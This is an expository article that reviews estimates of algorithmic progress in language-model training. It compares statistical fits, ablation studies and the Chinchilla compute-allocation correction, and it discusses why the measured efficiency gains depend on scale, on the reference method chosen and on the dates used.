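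In an online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the researchers said that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale, so few people try to make new algorithms run well on small budgets. They expected the resulting shortage of low-budget models that use new algorithms to make compute and data look more important than they are.

Ho and colleagues tried 15 forms of the formula, which differed in whether methods improved the use of parameters, data or both, and in which coefficients could vary between test texts. They combined each form with six settings for a penalty on large coefficients, which made 90 candidates. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they fitted each candidate to all models but one, predicted the loss of the one left out, and repeated this for every model. A formula that only fits quirks of the data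 does badly on this test.

The preferred form lets A and B differ between test texts but uses the same exponents and time coefficients for all of them. It explained about 91% of the variation in the losses it was meant to predict. Another form did slightly better, but it had two more coefficients and gave a separate rate of progress for each text.

### From coefficients to a halving time

If the data term shrinks at a rate b per year and depends on D with exponent β, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the dataset by e^(b/β). Likewise, it has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by e^(a/α). Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up:

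halving time in years = ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

The final version of the paper gives α = 0.083, a = −0.001, β = 0.030 and b = 0.038. The parameter rate is −0.001/0.083, or −0.01, and the data rate is 0.038/0.030, or 1.27. Their sum is about 1.25 a year, which means a 3.5-fold gain each year and a halving time of 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months for this form because they refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of the data and took the median.

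The result depends heavily on β, a small and uncertain number in the denominator. The 90% interval for β runs from 0.020 to 0.050. With the other coefficients unchanged, the low end gives a halving time of 4.4 months and the high end gives 11 months.

These coefficients attribute all of the progress to better use of data and none to better use of parameters, but that split is unreliable. Across the resamples, high values of a went with low values of b, so the fit determines total progress much better than the separate contributions of data and parameters. According to Epoch AI, small changes to the fitting procedure could make the fit attribute most of the gain to parameters instead.

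### How the uncertainty grew

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, reported a halving time of about 8 months with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The final version kept the 8 months but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is much wider even though a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one. Ho and colleagues had rechecked their data and corrected errors between the two versions, but the interval widened mainly because the first interval came from the preferred form alone, while the second combined the results of many forms. The table uses 95% intervals throughout so that the estimates are comparable.

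| Halving time in months | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred form | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Many forms combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, since nobody knows which form is right. Its range of 2 to 22 months corresponds to a yearly gain of anywhere from 64-fold to 1.5-fold. Parker Whitfill of MIT also found an error in the code, but Epoch AI reports that it changed the numbers little.

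Some choices affect the estimate more than that error did. Ho and colleagues defined D as the size of the dataset, although many older models went through the same text dozens or hundreds of times. When they counted every token the model processed, including repeats, the halving time dropped to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single pass for models whose number of passes was unknown, it dropped to 1.7 months, with an interval that included no progress. They had good reason to reject these definitions, because a model learns less from each repetition of the same text. A definition that allowed for those diminishing returns gave 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how they treated the missing pass counts.

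### Compute contributed more than methods

A halving time of 7.5 months over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 compounds to an efficiency gain of 2^14.4, or about 22,000. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute accounts for roughly three fifths of that growth.

The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of 10,000-fold, though this is partly because hardly anyone trained very large language models in 2014. Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty in the halving time. The preferred form's halving time of 6.1 months would give a gain of about 210,000-fold. Halving times of 22 and 2 months would give gains of 30-fold and about 10^16-fold, and the second is not believable. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest halving times.

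They also divided the improvement between compute and methods using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. They changed the factors one at a time from an old model's values to a new model's, recorded how much each change lowered the predicted perplexity, and averaged each factor's effect over every possible order. Between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and GPT-3, larger models account for 50% of the improvement, more data for 26% and better use of data for 24%. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, the shares are 63%, 30% and 7%.

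Across all the pairs they compared, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the gains to scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu had found a more even split in image recognition, where algorithms explained 25 to 70% of the gains.

### What the date term picks up

A date coefficient captures everything that changed over the years, whether or not it was progress in training. For example, developers gradually let models read more text at once, which makes the next token easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this lowered loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Longer contexts can reasonably count as a better method, but then the compute saved by better training algorithms is a smaller part of the total.

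Changes in testing are harder to defend as progress. In one older network, splitting text into pieces of words instead of whole words cut perplexity by about 30%. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters lowered its perplexity on WikiText by about a third, from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so either change could look like three or four years of progress.

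They answer that testing procedures did not change enough from year to year to explain a steady 10% fall. Their checks support this. Adjusting for vocabulary size gave a halving time of 5.5 months, and using only models trained on the benchmark's own training text gave 5.7 months, both close to the main fit's 6.1 months.

### Laboratories are not equally good

The formula also treats all models published on the same date as if they were built with equally good methods. Ho himself later called this assumption clearly false in his essay for Epoch AI.

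Differences between laboratories would only add noise if they had nothing to do with how much compute each laboratory used. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that they are probably related, because laboratories choose their training budgets after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. To show the effect, he simplifies the formula to the data term and adds ε, the amount by which a laboratory's methods are better or worse than average for the date:

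ln L = ln B − β·ln D − b(Y−Y₀) − β·ε

Researchers do not observe ε, so a fit has to leave it out. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes part of their advantage to data. This makes the estimate of β too high and the estimated rate of progress, b/β, too low. The error goes the other way if laboratories with better methods use less data. Whitfill gives the example of a company whose algorithms are good enough to produce the leading model from a modest dataset, so it has no reason to use a larger one.

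Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of the dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume.

Whitfill also roughly estimates the actual error. Experiments that vary the data while keeping the method fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' first version had 0.04. Dividing b by 0.37 instead of 0.04 would make estimated progress about nine times slower, with a halving time of about six years instead of eight months. Methods would then have improved more slowly than chips.

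Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the factor of nine is probably too large. The experiments allowed for an irreducible loss, or floor, while Ho and colleagues' main formula did not, and fitting the same losses without a floor gives a smaller exponent. For example, on a curve with a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.1, loss falls from 2.90 to 2.53 as compute grows 100-fold. A curve without a floor that passes through the same two points has an exponent of 0.03. The time coefficient shrinks in about the same proportion, so the ratio b/β hardly changes. Combining b from one kind of formula with β from the other therefore exaggerates the error.

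Ho and colleagues found similar exponents when they allowed for a floor, but their fit then put the floor for WikiText-103 at zero, which cannot be right for real text. They attribute this to most of their models lying in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws look alike. Whitfill's objection still stands, but because the direction of the bias is unknown, it justifies widening the interval on both sides rather than dividing the estimate by nine.

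Methods and compute may also be linked over time, because developing new methods takes compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model METR's task lengths on the assumption that spending on compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. Because compute and task length both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute. Epoch AI lists their estimate of progress as threefold a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. The central figure matches Ho and colleagues'. But if compute drives the discovery of methods, the date coefficient partly measures research spending, and progress would slow down if that spending did.

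### A fit with developers in it

With enough models from each developer, researchers can estimate the differences between developers instead of assuming there are none. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most have open weights and come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and none are reasoning models. The paper measures performance by score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing.

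If y is the score as a fraction and C the training compute, the formula is:

ln(y/(1−y)) = constant + k·log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

The left-hand side, called the log-odds, stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where scores change slowly. Models are grouped into three release periods, and all models in a period share the same period effect. Likewise, all models from one developer share the same developer effect. The remainder is the part of a model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain. Raising 10 to the power of any effect divided by k converts that effect into a factor of compute.

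For the full sample, k is 0.789, so ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.789. The effect of the last period compared with the first is 0.692, so the progress that developers shared had the same effect as 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times more compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate although the models, the test and the formula are all different. The effect of the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, was already 0.702, so the fit shows no shared progress after that.

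The developer effects are larger. Microsoft and Nvidia are estimated to be about 61 times as efficient as the baseline of small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. These factors compare each developer with that baseline, not with another leading laboratory. The estimates for leading laboratories are very uncertain. OpenAI's factor is about 10, with a range of 1.4 to 79 within one standard error.

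As with distillation, part of the advantage may come from uncounted compute. Epoch AI gives Microsoft's Phi models as an example of training on synthetic data, which often comes from larger models.

### Why compute dominates at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues then compared the highest-scoring models in their first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in the log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, and this contributed 2.9, more than the whole increase. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the developers 0.3, while the remainder for the individual models subtracted 1.3.

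Neither end of that comparison is reliable. Llama 2 70B, the sample's best model of 2023, was well behind the real frontier. GPT-4 had come out a few months earlier and, according to leaked figures, used about 25 times as much compute. OpenAI has not disclosed the compute for GPT-4.5, so the figure is an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and the researchers acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain.

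The negative remainder suggests that this estimate may be too high. The remainder would be zero if GPT-4.5 had used about 44 times less compute, or close to 10^26 FLOP. Compute would then have grown about 110-fold and contributed 1.6 of the 2.5, which is still the largest share. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, and compute remained the main source of improvement at the frontier. The conclusion that compute mattered most is therefore much better supported than the estimate that compute grew 5,000-fold.

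### Factors from 7.5 to 8,000 in one dataset

The result is different at modest levels of performance. The first model from a major developer to score above 15% was Google's Flan UL2, which took 10^23.1 FLOP to train. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B passed that score with 10^21.4 FLOP, 50 times less. If small developers are included, the compute required fell nearly 8,000-fold.

These factors differ so much because the 7.5 is the average model's gain over time for the same developer, while the 50 compares record holders from two companies. According to the formula, shared progress supplied a factor of 7.5 and the step from Google's methods to Nvidia's supplied about another 10. Together, these cover both the saving in compute and Minitron's slightly higher score. But the formula keeps each developer's effect constant over the whole period, so the factor of 10 does not mean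 that either company improved that much. The 10^21.4 FLOP for Minitron also leaves out the training of the larger model that Nvidia cut down and retrained to make it.

The factor of 8,000 comes from picking the most efficient of several hundred models. Even among models from a single developer, after adjusting for release date, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs about 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to perform equally well. If this spread follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of 800 models would be about 100 times as efficient as a typical one, even without any progress over time. Small developers probably vary even more.

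The leaderboard's 770 models also share 211 base models, so many are reworked versions of the same one. When a reworked model has no token count of its own, the researchers use its base model's count. If later training on mathematics or test-like questions then raises the model's score, the model looks more efficient because the compute for that training isn't counted.

Even the estimate of shared progress depends on which models the fit includes. Mertens and colleagues published coefficients for three smaller samples, and applying their conversion formula to these coefficients gives very different results.

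| Sample | Gain in log-odds from tenfold compute | Effect of last period | Shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5-fold |
| 122 models from major developers | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2-fold |
| The 61 of these with less compute | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7-fold |
| The 61 of these with more compute | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51-fold |

The figures of 2.2 and 1.7 are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. The figure of 51 is high partly because it is calculated by dividing by the effect of compute, which is very small for the larger models. Errors in the compute estimates would make that effect look smaller than it is, and many of the large models are closed, with only rough estimates available. The results also depend on the test used. On a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress for the full sample was 11-fold, and the spread within developers was 186-fold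 rather than 41-fold.

### The same gain at every scale

In Ho and colleagues' formula, a better method brings the same efficiency gain in a run of 10^17 FLOP as in one of 10^25 FLOP. They tested this assumption by also fitting three forms with other kinds of exponents. Some of these exponents could change over time, so newer methods could have steeper scaling curves. The three forms explained between 88 and 91% of the variation, almost as much as the preferred one. The data are therefore not enough to tell whether progress moved the whole curve or made it steeper, although the two possibilities have very different consequences for small models.

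About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, so the estimated gain is mostly an average over that range. Ho and colleagues warn against applying it outside that range. They found no compelling evidence that a developer using every modern technique could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one. Someone with a 2014 compute budget therefore could not expect a 22,000-fold reduction in compute.

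Mertens and colleagues checked whether the effect of compute changed between their three periods and found no significant difference. But their sample covers only two and a half years, and among models from major developers, the effect was more than twice as large for the smaller models as for the larger ones. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute and the method independently, which would also remove the bias that arises when laboratories choose their own budgets.

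## Which changes to the model recipe mattered, and at what scale

A statistical fit can estimate how much methods improved in total, but not which inventions were responsible. To find that out, researchers use ablations, in which they replace one component of a modern model with its older counterpart and retrain the model. The modern component's efficiency gain is how many times more compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss.

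Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations to find out where Ho and colleagues' estimated 22,000-fold gain came from. They published their study in November 2025, and a version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They have since revised it, changing some of the numbers.

### Small gains from single changes

The ablations used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text with 20 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues tried several learning rates for each version and compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached. A modern Transformer reaches that loss with about 10^15 FLOP, a hundred-billionth of the compute used in the largest training runs.

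| Older component | Modern component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after each layer | Normalisation before each layer | 1.87 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW optimiser | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |

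Normalisation methods such as LayerNorm and RMSNorm rescale the numbers that pass between layers to keep them in a workable range. Position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens. An activation is a simple non-linear step inside a layer.

These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reversing the changes in normalisation, position encoding, activation and schedule all at once. Based on the separate results, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. This is probably because an old component does worse in a modern network than among the parts it was designed for. Ablations done one at a time therefore overstate what each invention added.

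Over the whole period, the combined gain was again smaller than the product of the separate gains. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard language model design before 2017, compared with 21.7 times when the separate gains are multiplied. The combined figures also depend on the method of comparison. They come from curves fitted to many runs. Comparing single training runs instead makes the modern Transformer 2.7 times as efficient as the retro Transformer and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

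Some changes were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These multiply to about 9.6. Combined with the factor of 7.9 measured in the ablations, the total is about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

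In an earlier experiment, a team at the University of Chicago also found a modest gain at small scale, of about 3.5, from combining LayerNorm, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in a GPT-2-style model with 165 million parameters (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations, so the gain may not be purely a saving in FLOP.

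### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the missing gains appear only in larger runs. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, and fitted a scaling law to each design. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to access all earlier tokens directly.

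The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Nearly all of the increase therefore came with the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, and later refinements added only 0.004.

A small difference in exponents has a large effect over a wide range of compute. Suppose both designs have the same irreducible loss E, and write A and α for the LSTM and A′ and α′ for the Transformer. If the Transformer uses compute C, the LSTM reaches the same loss with compute C_L when:

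A·C_L^(−α) = A′·C^(−α′)

Solving for C_L and dividing by C gives the efficiency gain:

C_L/C = K·C^(α′/α − 1)

K is a constant that depends on A, A′ and α. The formula is the same as the earlier one for a steeper curve, except that C is now the newer method's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by the same factor.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives two data points from the first version of the study. The modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Compute rose 30-fold between these points and the gain rose 4.1-fold, so the gain grows as compute to the power 0.42, or 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Extending this trend over the eight tenfold increases from 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of 6.3 × 2.6^8, or about 14,000 if the 2.6 is left unrounded.

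The revised exponents give a slightly lower power of 0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1). The table shows how the two versions diverge from a shared starting value of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP.

| Compute used by the Transformer | Gain over the LSTM with a power of 0.42 | Gain with a power of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26 | 24 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 290 | 220 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 2,000 | 1,300 |
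| 10^23 FLOP | 14,000 | 8,000 |

Epoch AI's own extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. An exponent of 0.44 would be enough to produce that figure. The two designs are close together within the range of the experiments, and the huge numbers come entirely from extending the lines beyond that range. Extended toward less compute, the lines meet at around 10^13 FLOP, where a researcher would have had no reason to prefer the Transformer.

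### Dividing compute between model size and data

The other large gain came from correcting a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. With the same compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models, so ten times the compute called for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that data should grow at least as fast as the model, and used this balance to train a model called Chinchilla.

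Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this correction rather than measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss is correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a budget of 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.12 predicted by the formula. The formula's best split of the same compute is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.01. A smaller run with the best split for its own budget could reach a loss of 2.12 with about a seventh of the compute.

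The gain grows with scale, from a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 46 at 10^25. This may explain why researchers took two years to find the mistake. It made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs at different balances.

These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, but they didn't. GPT-3, for example, was trained on far more data than the rule prescribes for its compute budget. According to the formula, a balanced run could have matched GPT-3 with a third of its compute, while a run that followed the rule strictly would have used 11 times as much compute as needed. For GPT-2, the figures may instead understate the waste. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up post by Gundlach, cites GPT-2's many passes over the same text as a reason to think that some older models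 were trained less efficiently than the study assumed.

### How much of the total depends on scale

The ICML version puts the total efficiency gain by 2023 at 6,930-fold, with close to 90% of it due to scale-dependent changes. That percentage is a share of the gain's logarithm, because efficiency gains multiply. If it were exactly 90%, the scale-dependent changes would contribute a factor of about 2,900 and everything else a factor of 2.4.

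The current text lowers the total to 3,360. At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the move from the LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan's balance gives a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7, and changes that help equally at every scale give 2.6. The scale-dependent share is 88%, almost unchanged even though the total fell by half. Over the 11 years from 2012, the earlier and current totals correspond to gains of 2.2-fold and 2.1-fold a year.

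The remaining gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate is a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could account for it. The 22,000-fold figure is so uncertain that a closer match would not have been much stronger evidence.

The first version of the study gave higher figures for the 2025 compute frontier, which the study puts at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, reported that two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, accounted for 91% of the gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the total gain at that frontier as 21,400-fold. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the total gain would have been 155-fold.

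So algorithmic progress has helped large developers much more than small ones. A small developer with 10^16 FLOP gained perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have given, while the largest developers gained a factor of thousands from the same published ideas.

### Why the measured rate depends on the reference

If the efficiency gain grows with compute, it can rise every year without anyone inventing anything. Suppose every developer switched from LSTMs to Transformers and made no further changes to the model. If compute grew fourfold a year, the gain over the LSTM would rise by a factor of 4^0.39, or 1.7, each year. If compute only doubled each year, the factor would be 1.3, and if compute stopped growing, the gain would stay constant.

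The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their gain over Transformers that use all their parameters for every token stays at a factor of 2, which counts as zero progress. Both results are correct, but a forecast based on the first could predict years of rapid progress while developers make none relative to the methods they already use.

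The estimated rate of progress also depends on the dates chosen. Forethought calculates that from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the compute frontier and about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. In his follow-up post, Gundlach spreads the same 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP over 2012 to 2023, for a doubling time of about 18 months. Neither the 13-month nor the 18-month average describes steady progress, because most of the 155-fold gain came from one change, the switch to Transformers. A developer already using them in 2018 gained very little of it afterwards.

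It is less clear how far this undermines Ho and colleagues' fit. One critic argued in an online discussion that a fit should find no progress if later models are no better than earlier ones with equal compute. That would be right with plentiful data, but Ho and colleagues had too little to tell a steeper curve from a parallel shift, so a steeper curve could easily look like a steady stream of inventions.

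### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments in the first version used 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10^17. As Epoch AI points out, an estimate at 10^23 FLOP extrapolates by five orders of magnitude, or six for LSTMs. At larger scales, LSTMs might stop following their power law, or the gap between the curves might narrow.

Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the curves fixed at the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the curve's other coefficient unchanged, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first test is fairer because the second also alters the losses within the measured range, but even the first leaves the total uncertain by a factor of about ten in each direction. In both tests, the Transformer and the Chinchilla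 correction still accounted for most of the gain.

The statistical error in the exponents is only about 0.001, but this understates the uncertainty because the LSTMs may have been tuned less well than the Transformers. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues chose a learning rate for each design and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search might find settings that make LSTMs scale better, which would reduce the Transformer's advantage. But the training sequences were only 128 tokens long, and longer ones might have increased the advantage, because attention is most useful for connecting distant parts of a text.

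Mixture-of-experts is the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues counted as equally useful at every scale, but it may not belong in that group, and better evidence on it would probably increase the scale-dependent share. In a comment on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of the study, one reader objected that a factor of 2 was too low for the gain from these models. Mixture-of-experts models do best with more training tokens per active parameter than dense models, so comparisons that give both the same amount of data understate the gain. The reader cited experiments with a factor of about 3 when one in eight experts is active and 6 when one in 32 is. Forethought cites one study with a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another with a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The sizes differ, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

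The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved in the year before its essay even though training compute grew little, which a steeper curve alone cannot explain. The study's evidence is about how models reached a given pretraining loss, so it does not show that most of the recent gains in usefulness came from larger runs.

Josephson's team had drawn a similar distinction between "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" advances. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory needed for attention, is compute-dependent because it gave no training gain in their small model but became important in larger ones. Josephson defines an advance as compute-independent if its benefit appears at small scale and then continues or grows. The Transformer fits that definition in Gundlach and colleagues' measurements, where it was already 6.3 times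 as efficient at 10^15 FLOP, but Josephson classes it as compute-dependent. His estimate that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain therefore cannot be compared directly with the 90% in the later study.

### Another way of adding up the gains

Steven Byrnes (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He counts the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction as major advances, and estimates that all other changes to the core learning method have added a factor of less than about 10 since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. That total includes a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for tricks their study left out. Byrnes relies heavily on the same study and writes that he has no experience of training language models, so his estimate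 is a useful synthesis but does not independently confirm the study's findings.

He treats several other kinds of progress separately. Longer context windows are clearly valuable, but he has no figure for them. Better data and post-training also matter, though he doubts that post-training can be expressed as an efficiency gain. Hardware-specific optimisation takes a lot of work, but its gains are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

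Published training runs support the idea of a ceiling. One commenter listed the share of theoretical chip speed that runs achieved: 30% for a model trained on one chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Engineers kept utilisation roughly constant while spreading the work over thousands more chips, which makes high utilisation harder to achieve.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes takes Amodei to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold since Transformer language models arrived, and he cannot find changes that account for that much. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, sees utilisation drop from 60% to 40%, and then restores it to 60%, its engineers may count a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. Anyone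 who also counts all the new chips as growth in compute has counted the same improvement twice.

Amodei was describing the current rate, though, not an average over seven years. He also wrote that laboratories regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Byrnes multiplies such gains to estimate what Amodei must believe, but the retro Transformer experiment suggests that this method is unreliable. If laboratories test each change separately, each gain could be real and their product still much larger than the finished model's total gain.

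The commenter also objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six inventions, while the developers of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 describe dozens of others, including the optimiser Muon, with a roughly twofold gain. One of the study's researchers replied that these inventions came after the period the study covers. That answers the objection to the historical total, but leaves open whether Transformers have improved faster since 2023.

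Byrnes checked his categories against the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. He suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers so that they multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. Gundlach separately analysed an earlier replication of GPT-2, from 2024, and was left with a factor of about 2 for optimisation after allowing for hardware and FLOP. He warns that the underlying figures could be off by a factor of four.

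Much of the 33-fold fall in the NanoGPT speedrun's record training time came from catching up with known techniques, and contestants tune everything for one small model, including with tricks that are unlikely to work in larger ones. The fall therefore conflicts less with these modest estimates than it may seem to. Gundlach estimates that progress at this scale was about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, close to his study's rate at 10^18 FLOP. For 2019 to 2023 alone, however, the speedrun implies 6.8-fold progress in total and the study only 2.9-fold.

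### Removing limits to scaling

All of these estimates treat a better architecture as a way to save compute. Beren Millidge (2026), in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, argues that a better architecture's main purpose is to remove obstacles that stop developers from using more compute productively. On this view, a smooth scaling law appears only after researchers have dealt with whatever would otherwise make larger models fail.

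Depth is a simple example. A network learns by passing a correction signal back through its layers, and in a plain stack each layer multiplies that signal. If each multiplies it by 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold over 100 layers and the network becomes unstable. If each multiplies it by 0.9, the signal shrinks to about 1/38,000 and the early layers hardly learn. Residual connections, which all modern networks use, instead add each layer's output to a running total. The signal can travel back along that total without being multiplied at every layer, so much deeper networks become trainable.

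LSTMs have a similar problem over time, because the signal must pass back through every token. They also must compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. Attention removed both limits. According to Millidge, researchers came to understand scaling laws only a few years after the Transformer because language models were very hard to scale meaningfully before it.

Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. While writing an answer, a model must also repeatedly read stored data about the earlier tokens, which is slow because current chips calculate much faster than they fetch data from memory. Grouped-query attention reduces the stored data and, according to Millidge, helped extend context windows from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. Sparse attention reads only a selected part of the stored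 data, but the work of choosing that part still grows with the square of the text's length.

Mixture-of-experts models save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. Millidge estimates that the largest models without this design have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest with it have about 10 trillion. Part of the gain is that a model can store much more information without a matching rise in operations per token.

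Some of these changes would show little benefit in a small ablation. In attention, the network scores each earlier token and converts the scores into weights with an exponential function. A difference of 5 between two scores makes one weight about 150 times the other, and a difference of 20 makes it nearly 500 million times as large. As models grow, scores can spread so far apart that training becomes unstable. QK norm prevents this by normalising the quantities used to calculate the scores. Millidge writes that it does little for the loss of a small model but is vital for training a large one. Testing it on a model with 3.6 million parameters would therefore show an efficiency gain of about 1x, which means almost no improvement.

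Millidge also suggests why gains might grow with compute. He thinks of bottlenecks as inefficiencies that start small and compound with scale, rather than as hard limits. Removing one would save a little compute in a small run and a lot in a large one, which is the pattern Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer. Millidge offers this as an intuition, and nobody has shown that it holds for most architectural changes.

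Whether a gain counts as quantitative or qualitative can also depend on scale. On the extrapolated curves, an LSTM would need about 10^27 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10^23. That is roughly ten times the largest current runs, so the Transformer's advantage at that scale would count as quantitative. To match a Transformer trained with 10^25 FLOP, an LSTM would need more than 10^29. Even if the largest runs grow 125-fold by 2030, as some forecasts suggest, they would reach only about 10^28, so the advantage would count as qualitative. An LSTM also processes tokens one after another, so it could not use that much compute efficiently even if a developer could afford it.

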